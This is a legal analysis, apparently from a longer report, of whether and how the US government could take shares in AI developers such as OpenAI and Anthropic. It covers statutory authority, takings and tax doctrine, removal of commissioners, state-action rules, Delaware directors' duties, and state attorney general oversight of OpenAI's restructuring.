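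Broad contracting language has a limit, however. The Biden administration helped create Natcast, a nonprofit, to run a semiconductor research program with up to $7.4 billion of public money. The Commerce Department cited its general contracting power under the CHIPS Act as authority for this, but the Office of Legal Counsel called that power "the antithesis of a specific authorization." Similar language may therefore support a minority stake, but not the creation or takeover of a company that does the government's work.

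Title III of the Defense Production Act is the most promising of these laws for a government that wants shares in an AI developer. It lets the president buy industrial resources and critical technology, and pay to develop production, "without regard to the limitations of existing law." Harrell thinks that phrase might override the Government Corporation Control Act. The president still can't spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and normally must find that American industry, without help, won't supply what national defense needs in time. That finding was plausible for MP Materials, which competes with subsidized Chinese mines. It would be hard to justify for OpenAI, which received $11 billion from investors in November, though a secure data center built only for the military might qualify.

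The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose or negotiate conditions to reduce a national-security risk that results from a foreign investment. The statute neither mentions nor excludes golden shares, and a company can always abandon the deal rather than accept one. CFIUS has no power over a developer just because its models are dangerous. If a foreign fund bought a stake with access to OpenAI's technology, CFIUS could restrict that access. It would find it much harder to justify a permanent veto over every model OpenAI released in the United States, since most of that risk would exist without the foreign investor.

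The Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in projects abroad, has the clearest authority to own shares in companies. In 2018, Congress expressly allowed it to buy or "otherwise acquire" shares as a minority investor. Harrell suggests the agency could arguably accept shares that a company had promised to another agency. But its purpose is international development, so it could more easily justify owning part of an OpenAI data center in a poorer country than part of OpenAI itself.

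### Accepting shares as a gift

A donated stake costs no public money, but some agency still needs legal authority to accept it. American Action Forum's *AI* argues that Congress would have to establish a fund, name an agency to hold OpenAI's shares, and decide how to sell them and use the proceeds. That is right for the kind of fund Altman proposed, but a simple gift probably wouldn't need new legislation, because two existing laws would allow one on terms that neither Altman nor the administration seems to want.

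The Treasury can accept donated shares if the donor gives them to reduce the national debt, but it must then sell them. The public would get no votes or dividends, and the debt would shrink very slightly. The Commerce Department has more flexibility because it can accept and hold gifts that help its own work. Lutnick could argue that a stake in OpenAI helps the department promote American industry, but it would be hard to argue that sending a check to every household does.

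Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, an official who received money from the shares for the government would have to deposit it in the Treasury unless another law provided otherwise. The Constitution forbids anyone to spend money from the Treasury without an appropriation from Congress, so if OpenAI paid the government a $1 billion dividend, the president could not divide it among the public on his own authority. The Commerce Department's gift law creates an exception by keeping gift money in a separate account, but the money can be used only for the department's purposes.

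OpenAI might avoid all this by giving the shares to a private trust that paid households directly. A lumber dispute with Canada provides a partial precedent. The Office of Legal Counsel (2006) approved a settlement under which a private foundation would distribute duties that the United States was holding, and found that this violated neither the receipts law nor the Government Corporation Control Act. A private trust might be even easier to defend, because OpenAI's shares would never have belonged to the government.

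The White House would have to stay out of setting up and running the trust, though. In the Natcast case, private trustees filed the papers that created the company, but the Commerce Department supplied draft bylaws, a draft certificate of incorporation and more than a dozen policies, along with lawyers to recommend them. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the department had itself established Natcast. Officials who wrote the rules for OpenAI's donation and chose the people who ran it would invite the same objection, at least if they used a corporation. They also wouldn't get any votes through a private trust they didn't control.

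Trump's executive order of February 2025 did not solve any of these problems. It told the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to plan a sovereign wealth fund, which a president may do. But an order can only direct officials to use powers that they or the president already have. It can't appropriate money or let an agency keep dividends that belong in the Treasury. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's order seizing the country's steel mills. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute makes the same point about the fund, which did not formally exist even though the government was accumulating shares.

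### Demanding shares for a permit

The Constitution's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. It also restricts some bargains. In a series of cases about building permits, beginning with *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government may require an owner to give up property for a permit only if the demand is connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it.

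If courts applied this test to AI, a government demand for 5% of a company's shares as a condition of releasing a model would probably fail, because handing over the shares would not make the model less dangerous. A demand for a safety observer on the board would be more likely to survive. But these cases are about land, and no court has extended them to shares in a technology company.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is a closer case. Raisin growers challenged a program that had required them to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support prices. The government argued that growers accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed, because selling raisins is ordinary business rather than a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. Releasing an AI model to American customers also looks like ordinary business.

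Companies have a weaker claim to sell abroad, since Congress and the president can restrict exports for national security reasons. But a company that gave up shares for an export license could cite the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which prohibits fees for considering a license application. The government would answer that the shares were a voluntary contribution, and a company that wanted another license might never sue.

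### A tax or a taking

The Sanders bill raises a harder constitutional question because the companies could not refuse the transfer. If a court treated the transfer as a tax, the Treasury could receive the shares without paying for them. If the court treated it as a taking, the government would have to pay their market value. At November prices, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would cost about $1.5 trillion, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

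The bill is based on a proposal by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Their paper *Sharing the Algorithm* relies on the breadth of Congress's taxing power and on a long history of taxes paid in goods or labor. Its best precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that made oyster packers give the state a tenth of their empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, also by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, says that company shares fit this model because the Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce.

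The shells show that a tax need not be paid in cash. They don't settle whether the government can demand half of a company, with the votes attached, because a packer that gave up a tenth of its shells still had full control of its business.

It is also unclear whether shares are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as any other. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices thought that a general obligation to pay money was not a taking, but an order to surrender a particular asset is more likely to be one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call fungibility the most substantial obstacle to their proposal and say no court has decided whether publicly traded shares qualify. Financial markets often treat such shares almost like cash. That might help defend the proposal as applied to Anthropic, but OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly.

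The U.S. Senate bill would require new shares of every class and would not accept cash instead, which makes it unnecessarily hard to argue that the requirement is a tax. Half of Anthropic's Class T shares, which carry only votes, would bring the Treasury no money, so a court might reasonably ask why a tax should collect them.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that issuing shares "does not confiscate the shares previously held, but simply dilutes their value." Shareholders do keep their certificates, and many ordinary taxes also make shares less valuable. But a founder whose special share goes from full control of a company to half control has lost something more specific than money. The government's defenders in *Horne* also pointed out that the raisin growers kept a right to some of the proceeds, and the Court still found a taking.

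Both sides could cite *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023). A Minnesota county had sold a woman's home for $40,000 to collect a $15,000 tax debt and kept the difference. The Court accepted that a government may seize property to collect a tax, but held that it may not keep more than the taxpayer owes. The Sanders bill defines the tax as half the shares, so there is no separate debt to compare with the property. A company would argue that Congress can't avoid the ruling by defining the debt as whatever the government wants to take.

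Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite three signs that courts use to distinguish taxes from takings. A tax usually falls on a broad group, doesn't single out a particular piece of property, and pays for the general welfare. The Sanders bill looks like a tax because it would cover every large AI company and could fund health care or housing, but it also looks like a taking because it requires specific shares. The control that comes with those shares is probably the bill's greatest weakness in court.

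Congress could strengthen the bill by letting companies choose between giving shares and paying cash of equal value. Most would still have to give shares, since a company like OpenAI could hardly raise $625 billion. But if companies could also choose the class of shares, they would presumably give non-voting ones, and the government would not get the power over them that Sanders wants.

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at Michigan, thinks the main value of the proposal is regulatory and that it gives the public too little power. A golden share could give the government that power, or Congress could treat AI companies as public utilities. Legislators once applied the utility idea to hotels, ice plants and milk as well as railroads and electricity, and the Supreme Court upheld New York's control of milk prices in *Nebbia v.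 New York* (1934). Utility regulation would be easier to defend under the Constitution than taking half the shares, though a regulator that left a company no fair return on its investment could still face a takings claim.

### The rule on direct taxes

Even if the share transfer is a tax, it might still be unconstitutional, because Congress must apportion a "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but a tax on half of a company's shares is not a tax on its income.

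Apportionment would make the bill unworkable. West Virginia has about half a percent of the country's people, so its companies would owe about half a percent of the tax. That would be roughly $35 billion if the tax were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, although the state has almost no AI industry. California has most of the leading developers but less than an eighth of the population, so its companies' share of the tax would be far smaller than their share of the industry.

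The government would call the tax an excise (a tax on an activity), as the bill does. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), decided before the Sixteenth Amendment, the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate income because it treated it as a tax on doing business as a corporation. Congress could similarly say it was taxing the business of selling AI and using the company's equity to measure the amount.

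The companies would argue that the tax is a property tax under another name. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court struck down an income tax partly because it reached income from property, and in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it confirmed that taxes on personal property are direct. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax could qualify as an excise but would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. They discuss the direct-tax objection only in a footnote, where they note that the scope of the apportionment rule is uncertain. *Moore v. United States* (2024) did not settle the matter. The Court upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits but expressly avoided deciding whether Congress may tax wealth.

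The result is hard to predict. Old legal authority supports the excise argument, but the Sanders bill would take half of a company's value rather than a percentage of its earnings. A smaller tax on AI sales, payable in shares, would look much more like a normal excise.

### Starr v. United States

The largest lawsuit over a government's shares came from the rescue of AIG, whose stock a trust held for the Treasury. Starr International, one of AIG's biggest shareholders, led by former AIG chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011 for tens of billions of dollars. It argued that the government had no right to demand almost 80% of AIG in return for a loan. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the rescue and is now an Anthropic trustee, testified at the trial.

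In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its authority by taking an ownership stake in AIG. The statute allowed the Reserve to make emergency loans and set their interest rate, but it did not mention taking ownership of the borrower. Wheeler still awarded nothing to Starr, the AIG shareholder that had sued, because without the loan AIG would probably have gone bankrupt, leaving its shareholders with worthless stock.

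Both sides appealed. In May 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that Starr lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. If the government had acquired AIG's new shares unlawfully, the injury was to AIG, and shareholders suffered only because they owned part of the company. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to join the suit. The appeals court threw out Wheeler's finding that the deal was illegal without deciding whether he was right, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

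Starr tried to use an exception in Delaware law for cases where a controlling shareholder issues itself shares at the other shareholders' expense. The appeals court held that the exception did not apply because the government had not controlled AIG before the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court abolished the exception in 2021, so the argument would now be even harder for an investor in OpenAI or Anthropic to make.

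If OpenAI's board gave the government 5%, an unhappy investor probably couldn't sue the government for the dilution, because the claim would belong to OpenAI, which had agreed to the deal. The investor might have a case against the directors under state law. The ruling would give the government much less protection from a lawsuit over a compulsory tax, because the company would be an unwilling party and could sue for itself.

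Wheeler's reasoning is not binding, but it is still a warning for agencies. Harrell's case for the recent deals depends heavily on statutes that neither mention shares nor prohibit them, and Wheeler read similar silence as a lack of permission. Damages would also be easier to prove today, because nobody could say that OpenAI's shares would have been worthless without the government's help.

### Major questions, and who could sue

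Anyone who did get into court could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to have clearly authorized any agency decision of vast economic and political significance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court relied partly on this doctrine to strike down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt, although the statute let the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules.

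The program has grown since the Intel purchase, which the government could describe as a single investment of $8.9 billion. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. A court would be very unlikely to consider taking 5% of every leading AI developer a minor question, because it would involve hundreds of billions of dollars and a technology that the president considers vital to national security.

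The government's best reply is that it would be contracting with willing companies, not imposing rules on them. That may not be enough, because canceling student debt didn't impose anything on borrowers either. The Justice Department also weakened the government's position by citing *Biden v. Nebraska* in the Natcast opinion to show that general contracting language was not specific permission. The department could answer that the Government Corporation Control Act requires specific permission and that no similar requirement covers minority stakes.

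Finding a plaintiff with standing to challenge a government stake is often harder than finding a legal argument against it. Harrell lists three possible plaintiffs besides the companies that agreed: an applicant that lost a grant or license because it refused to give up shares, a competitor, and a diluted shareholder. Under *Starr*, the shareholder has the weakest claim to standing. The applicant has the clearest injury because it was denied a specific grant or license. A competitor would have to show that it lost business because of the government's stake, for example when an agency canceled its contract and bought from the partly government-owned company instead.

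Taxpayers generally can't sue just because they think the government is misusing public money. A donation to the government would be especially hard to challenge, since the government would have spent nothing and denied no one a permit. The Intel deal has still led to a lawsuit, so officials can't assume that no one will sue.

Harrell thinks Congress should act before the courts rule. It could use spending bills to bar agencies from buying shares, or demanding them from grant recipients, without express permission, or it could pass a modern version of the 1945 Act with rules for holding and managing stakes. Congress could also authorize a stake in an AI company, which would settle most of the legal dispute.

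On lawsuits by people harmed by a model, Avi-Yonah points out that shareholders are generally not liable for what their companies do, and that sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the government only where it allows them to, would also give the government some protection. A small public stake would therefore not make taxpayers responsible for OpenAI's debts.

### Could the president fire the Sanders commissioners?

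Sanders's bill limits the president's grounds for removing members of the commission that would vote the public's shares, because he wanted the commission to be independent. Congress had set the same limits for the Federal Trade Commission, and the Supreme Court upheld them in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), six justices held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to fire the officials who use it. Congress can probably no longer protect the members of most regulatory commissions from being fired without cause.

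Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the AI commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve, but that resemblance may not protect its members from removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left the Federal Reserve's protection in place. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow because it found that the administration had not let the governor, Lisa Cook, answer the charges against her. The justices also based the exception on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new commission inside the Treasury would not share.

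A court following *Slaughter* would probably let the president fire the AI commissioners, because the commission would use public property to make private companies pursue goals that Congress had chosen. The commission's defenders could argue that voting shares is not executive power. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court declined to define that power fully, but treated writing regulations, judging cases and suing on behalf of the United States as parts of it, and the commission would do none of those things.

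That would give the president far more power than Sanders intended. A commissioner who refused to support the president's candidate for OpenAI's board could be fired the same day. No party could hold more than four of the seven seats, so Congress could reduce this power by requiring five commissioners to agree before the commission voted its shares. The president might respond by firing the opposition members, and because the bill sets no quorum, it is unclear whether the remaining members could then act. A quorum would stop a few loyalists from voting half the shares of every AI company, but it might also leave the public's shares without a vote.

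A court might also strike down the lists of candidates. The Constitution lets the president nominate senior officials, subject to the Senate's approval. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court ruled that Congress could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission. The AI bill leaves the nomination to the president, but it sets no minimum length for the lists from congressional leaders, so a leader could send a single name and effectively make the choice. Congress already recommends candidates for the head of the GAO, but the president can ask for more names in that case.

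The commission also may not be able to choose the public's directors. If these directors counted as federal officers, only the president, a court or the head of a department could appoint them. The commission then couldn't do so, because it would be part of the Treasury, which the Treasury secretary heads. The government would argue that the rule doesn't apply because directors of a private company exercise only the company's power.

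Antitrust law might also restrict the choice of directors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director of two large competitors. The commission could send different people to OpenAI and Anthropic, but American Action Forum objects that they would still represent the same owner. Regulators sometimes make this argument against investment firms that put representatives on the boards of competing companies. The argument would be harder to use against the government, because the Supreme Court has not treated the United States as a "person" under the antitrust laws.

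### When a company becomes part of the state

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a private developer refuses to let its model write a political speech, the user has no constitutional claim against it. That could change if public appointees controlled the developer.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, had rented a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's politics. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, refused to display it. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that this declaration could not exempt it from the First Amendment. A company is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to pursue governmental goals and keeps permanent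 authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A 5% stake or a single public director would fall far short of this threshold. Temporary control would not be enough either. In 1974 the Court treated Conrail, a freight railroad, as private even though the government would at first choose most of its directors, because that power was due to end as the company repaid its federal debts. On that reasoning, AIG did not become part of the government during its rescue.

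The Sanders bill comes much closer to meeting the rule in *Lebron*, because its commission would have to fill as many board seats as it could to pursue public goals, and would have no deadline for selling the shares. But the rule first requires that the government created the company, and private founders created OpenAI and Anthropic under Delaware law. Congress, by contrast, chartered the National Veterans Business Development Corporation in 1999, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel classed it as both a government corporation and an agency in *Status of National Veterans Business Development Corporation* (2004).

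A court might refuse to let the government avoid the First Amendment by taking over an existing company instead of founding one. The argument for refusing would be strongest for an AI business that the bill had forced to separate from a larger group, since that company would exist because of a federal law. Abdul El-Sayed's plan for a permanent public majority on every frontier company's board would raise the same question, even if the government owned no shares.

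If a court treated Anthropic as part of the government, the company would have less freedom than a private owner to enforce political preferences through Claude. Having Claude write campaign speeches for the president's party but not for the opposition would probably break the rule against viewpoint discrimination. Refusing to write any campaign speeches would be easier to defend. Lebron lost after his case went back to the appeals court, which allowed Amtrak to keep its longstanding policy of refusing political advertisements on that billboard.

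The government could try to avoid these limits by arguing that Claude's answers are government speech. The Supreme Court lets governments choose their own messages, and in 2015 it relied on that rule to let Texas reject a Confederate flag design for its license plates. If the argument worked for a chatbot, officials could make the chatbot praise them and criticize their opponents without violating the First Amendment. The argument fits chatbots poorly, because users write the prompts and few people would mistake a student's AI-generated essay for an official statement. But no court has decided whether it applies to them.

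If Anthropic and OpenAI were part of the state, other constitutional limits might apply. Both companies scan conversations for signs of misuse, and a user could argue that this is a government search under the Fourth Amendment. The companies might also lose their own free-speech defense against laws that regulate their models' output, because the First Amendment protects people from the government, not one part of the federal government from another.

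## Directors' duties, charity law and the state attorneys general

Even if federal law lets an agency accept shares in an AI company, state law determines whether the company's directors may give them away. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Section 122 of the Delaware Code lets a corporation make "donations for the public welfare" as well as for charitable, scientific or educational purposes. In the early years of the corporation, by contrast, courts treated charitable gifts as beyond a board's power, according to the teaching materials in Open Casebook.

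### When a board may give away shares

The gifts that Delaware judges have approved were far smaller than 5% of OpenAI. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the state's Court of Chancery upheld a gift of about $528,000 to a foundation that planned a camp for poor boys. The judge asked whether the amount was reasonable and used the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, then 5% of income, as a guide. The limit is now 10% of income, but OpenAI is losing money, and the gift Altman proposed would be worth $62.5 billion, more than a year of the company's revenue.

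A shareholder who sued to stop the gift would still have a difficult case. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts usually defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal interest in the decision. The shareholder would have to show something like waste, a transfer so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would approve it. OpenAI's directors could reply that the gift buys goodwill in Washington and makes a 50% tax less likely. But the more carefully they document what the company expects in return, the more the transfer looks like a payment for official favors.

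A board also can't issue new shares for nothing. Delaware requires the company to receive at least the stock's par value, an amount set in the charter that is often a fraction of a cent. If Anthropic's par value were a hundredth of a cent, the government would owe about $95,000 for shares worth $87.5 billion. Any benefit to the company can count as payment, so the requirement is mostly a formality, but courts have treated stock as void when a board ignored similar formalities.

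If the charter doesn't authorize enough shares for the gift, a majority of the voting stock must approve an amendment. A class whose rights the amendment would harm usually gets a separate vote. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would decide the general vote. Nasdaq also requires listed companies to get shareholder approval for most private share issues that are priced below the market and amount to 20% or more of the existing stock. A 5% stake would be well below that limit.

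OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General lists the decisions that need the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the company's mission, selling the company or its material assets, and creating most kinds of shares that can vote on directors. Diluting the Foundation's 26% stake is not on the list. So the company's board apparently would not need the Foundation's approval to give the government a 5% stake in shares that cannot vote on directors, although the Foundation could dismiss the directors for doing so.

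### Whether public-benefit status helps

Directors of an ordinary corporation may use its resources to benefit others only if they can connect doing so to the long-run interests of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist defended measures against a minority shareholder by arguing that the measures protected a culture of community service. The Court of Chancery rejected the argument because directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly give up on making money for its shareholders.

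Under the balancing duty in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not have to justify a gift as good for the share price. If they are informed and disinterested, a court will accept the balance they strike unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

PBC status makes a donated stake easier to defend, but the gift would still have to fit the public benefit named in the charter. Altman's proposed donation is a poor fit for OpenAI's stated benefit. The company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity, and a dividend for American households would go to about 4% of humanity. Anthropic's stated benefit concerns how it develops and maintains AI, which has little to do with paying dividends to households. Either board could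 more easily defend a gift to a fund that paid for safety research or helped people in many countries.

### Who can enforce the balancing duty

Members of the public can't enforce the directors' duty, even though it exists partly for their benefit. Under an earlier version of the same section, the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the charter promises them a benefit. Someone harmed by an OpenAI model might sue over the harm itself, but not over how the directors balanced competing interests.

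Only shareholders with a minimum stake can bring that claim. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) sets the minimum at 2% of the company's shares, which several shareholders can hold together. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At OpenAI, which is not listed, plaintiffs currently need about $25 billion of stock. At Anthropic, which is listed, the $2 million minimum equaled about 20,600 shares at the closing price on the first day of trading.

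If OpenAI went public, the stake a shareholder needs to sue over the balancing duty would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. Its directors would then have to take the duty more seriously, since a moderately rich critic could buy enough shares to sue. OpenAI had already filed confidentially for an initial public offering by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

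Under this rule, a government with 5% of OpenAI could sue over the balancing duty today, even if its shares elected no directors. If the same 5% were split among personal accounts for every American, each person would have about $184 of stock, and about 136 million of them would have to sue together. After a listing, about 10,900 would be enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't sue, because its single Class T share has no economic rights and is a tiny fraction of the company. The trust would have to replace the directors instead.

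Any of these plaintiffs would find it difficult to win. Delaware law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest, so they can nearly always argue that they considered all three and reached a reasonable result. The plaintiffs might also know very little about how the directors decided. Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit only once every two years, and the reports have to be more frequent or public only if the company's charter or bylaws require it.

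### The director a government nominates

A director owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, even if one shareholder chose the director. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule in *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987) to directors elected by a special class of stock, who owed that class no special duty. A government that picks a director therefore can't give that director orders.

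Suppose a company's board is split three to three on whether to release a profitable model, and the government's nominee has the last vote. Waiting three months for more tests would cost the company $8 billion and reduce the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. An accident would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. On average, waiting would save the company $2 billion in accident costs (0.02 × $100 billion), less than the $8 billion it would lose, but it would save everyone else $20 billion.

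At an ordinary corporation, the nominee should vote to release the model, because the delay would leave shareholders about $6 billion worse off. At a PBC, the nominee could defend either vote, since directors may count the $20 billion but must also consider the shareholders. At OpenAI, the nominee should vote to wait, because the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

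Real decisions rarely come with such clear numbers, and courts don't check directors' calculations. A director at an ordinary corporation could vote to delay a release on the grounds that an accident would ruin the company's reputation. The government's nominee is at greater legal risk when the government wants the delay for its own reasons. If Commerce Department officials asked for a three-month delay so that the military could have exclusive use of the model, or so that the release would come after an election, a director who simply obeyed would be disloyal to the company, whatever its legal form.

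A nominee who also works for the government, as the government's director at US Steel does, would face this problem constantly. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that a director's duty isn't relaxed because the director also serves someone else. Conflicted directors usually abstain, but then the government would lose its say on the decisions it most wanted to influence. A nominee also can't freely pass the board's confidential information to an agency, so the company and the government would need to agree in advance on what the director may share.

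### How the Sanders bill changes the duty

The Sanders bill would resolve the conflict in the government's favor. The U.S. Senate text would make it "a proper purpose" for the Treasury's representatives to advance the bill's five goals, which range from worker welfare to financial solvency, regardless of the company's charter or any duty under state law. That explicitly includes the duty to balance interests under a PBC statute. In the example above, the nominee could vote to wait because waiting was safer for the public, even at an ordinary corporation.

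Shareholders could not respond by suing, because the bill would protect both the representatives and any board action taken under the clause from liability or challenge "on the ground that it advanced those goals." American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* interprets this as immunity for private directors who vote with the government's representatives. That is probably the effect, because the board's action could not be challenged on that ground. The protection would not cover a director who took a bribe or traded on inside information, because the lawsuit would rest on a different ground.

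At OpenAI, the clause could weaken an existing safety rule. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, so they cannot weigh jobs, competition or the company's finances. The government's representatives could weigh all three. A representative could vote to release a risky model because a delay would lead to job losses or threaten the company's solvency, and shareholders could not challenge the vote. Public safety is one of the five goals, but the bill does not rank it above the others. Sanders could fix this by adding that the clause does not override a stricter duty in a company's charter.

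The bill also gives no one a right to sue a representative who ignores the goals, whereas shareholders can sue ordinary directors for breach of duty. The commission could choose someone else at the next election of directors, but an employee who lost a job or a customer harmed by a model would have no claim against the representative.

### Directors shared between competitors

The Clayton Act bans competitors from sharing directors, so a government with shares in several competing AI companies generally couldn't put the same person on more than one of their boards. The ban also covers officers. It applies if each company has more than roughly $50 million in capital and profits, with exceptions where the competing sales are very small. Regulators don't have to show that the shared director harmed anyone. The usual remedy is a resignation. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's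 board in 2009 while the Federal Trade Commission was examining the overlap.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly and are far above the size limit, so the government would need different directors for each. Those directors could still act alike, and American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the Sanders bill's rule against coordinating competitors when every representative has the same goals. If the government's directors at both companies voted in the same month to delay new models, a court would have trouble deciding whether they had coordinated or separately concluded that the models were dangerous.

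The bill's own ban on sharing directors with organizations outside AI would cause more disruption. OpenAI Report Card, a review by critics of the company's restructuring, counted 11 directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board in October 2026, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The Foundation is a charity, so on a literal reading those nine would have to choose between the two boards. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined both boards in July 2026, might also have to choose between the company and their main jobs. This part of the bill would end the overlap between the boards, which the critics have complained about for a year, though that may not be its purpose.

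### Why diluting the Foundation concerns the states

Unlike an ordinary shareholder, who can give shares to anyone, a charity holds its assets for a particular purpose, and its directors may have to answer to a state attorney general if they give those assets away. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business there, including those incorporated in other states.

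If OpenAI gave the government 5%, the Foundation would lose about $16.3 billion and the company would receive no cash, whereas selling new shares to an investor would at least bring in money. An attorney general could reasonably ask what the charity had gained. The Foundation's directors might answer that the gift protected it from a 50% tax, which would cost it $162.5 billion. If the gift eliminated that risk, it would be worth making as long as the tax had at least a 10% chance of becoming law. The Sanders bill seems less likely than that to pass, and no one could guarantee that Congress would not take half the company anyway.

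Nine of the Foundation's directors would also decide for both sides, since they run the company that would make the gift. They owe loyalty to the Foundation's mission, but at the company they must normally consider investors too. A deal that improved the company's relations with Washington might still be bad for the charity.

Giving up part of the Foundation's right to appoint directors would be more serious than losing some of its money. If the Foundation let the government choose even two or three directors, it could be outvoted on the board whenever some of its own appointees disagreed with it.

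### What OpenAI promised the two states

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both reviewed OpenAI's restructuring before it took effect in October 2025. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a state rarely intervenes at this level, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025). California's Rob Bonta negotiated alongside her. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments, which are largely the same in both states.

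| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it keeps its Class N stock |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the principles it will follow |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, never shareholders' money |
| Safety committee | It stays within the Foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions |
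| Boards | Most of the company's directors are independent, and people on both boards take yearly training on their separate duties |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| Reports and meetings | The company reports publicly each year, its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year |
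| Notice | The attorney general gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California |
| Outside experts | The Foundation reimburses the attorney general for experts who review those transactions |

Delaware obtained similar commitments on control, safety and the boards. It also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which is broad enough to cover some deals that are not on California's list. A gift of 5% in ordinary shares would probably not require notice to California, because it would not change control, the mission, the headquarters or Class N rights.

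Neither state has an express veto over later deals. The California Attorney General can demand more information after receiving a notice, and the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, so the office has some power to delay. If it still opposed the deal, it would have to go to court. The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the attorney general kept all his other legal rights. OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement without his written consent.

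The promise not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having told the attorney general everything material and on its information being accurate. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition of labor, charity and civic groups thinks that condition may not have been met. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from May, cites evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets and to review whether the overlapping boards can protect them.

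### Public oversight without shares

These terms may be more useful than a 5% stake to a government that wants to know what is happening inside OpenAI. The federal government owns 9.9% of Intel and has no special right to information. California's attorney general can meet OpenAI's senior executives every three months and have the Foundation pay for expert advice on major transactions, although the state owns no stake in the company. A state attorney general can also enforce the agreement without owning 2% of the company. The president could probably fire the members of the Sanders commission, but he can't fire a state attorney general.

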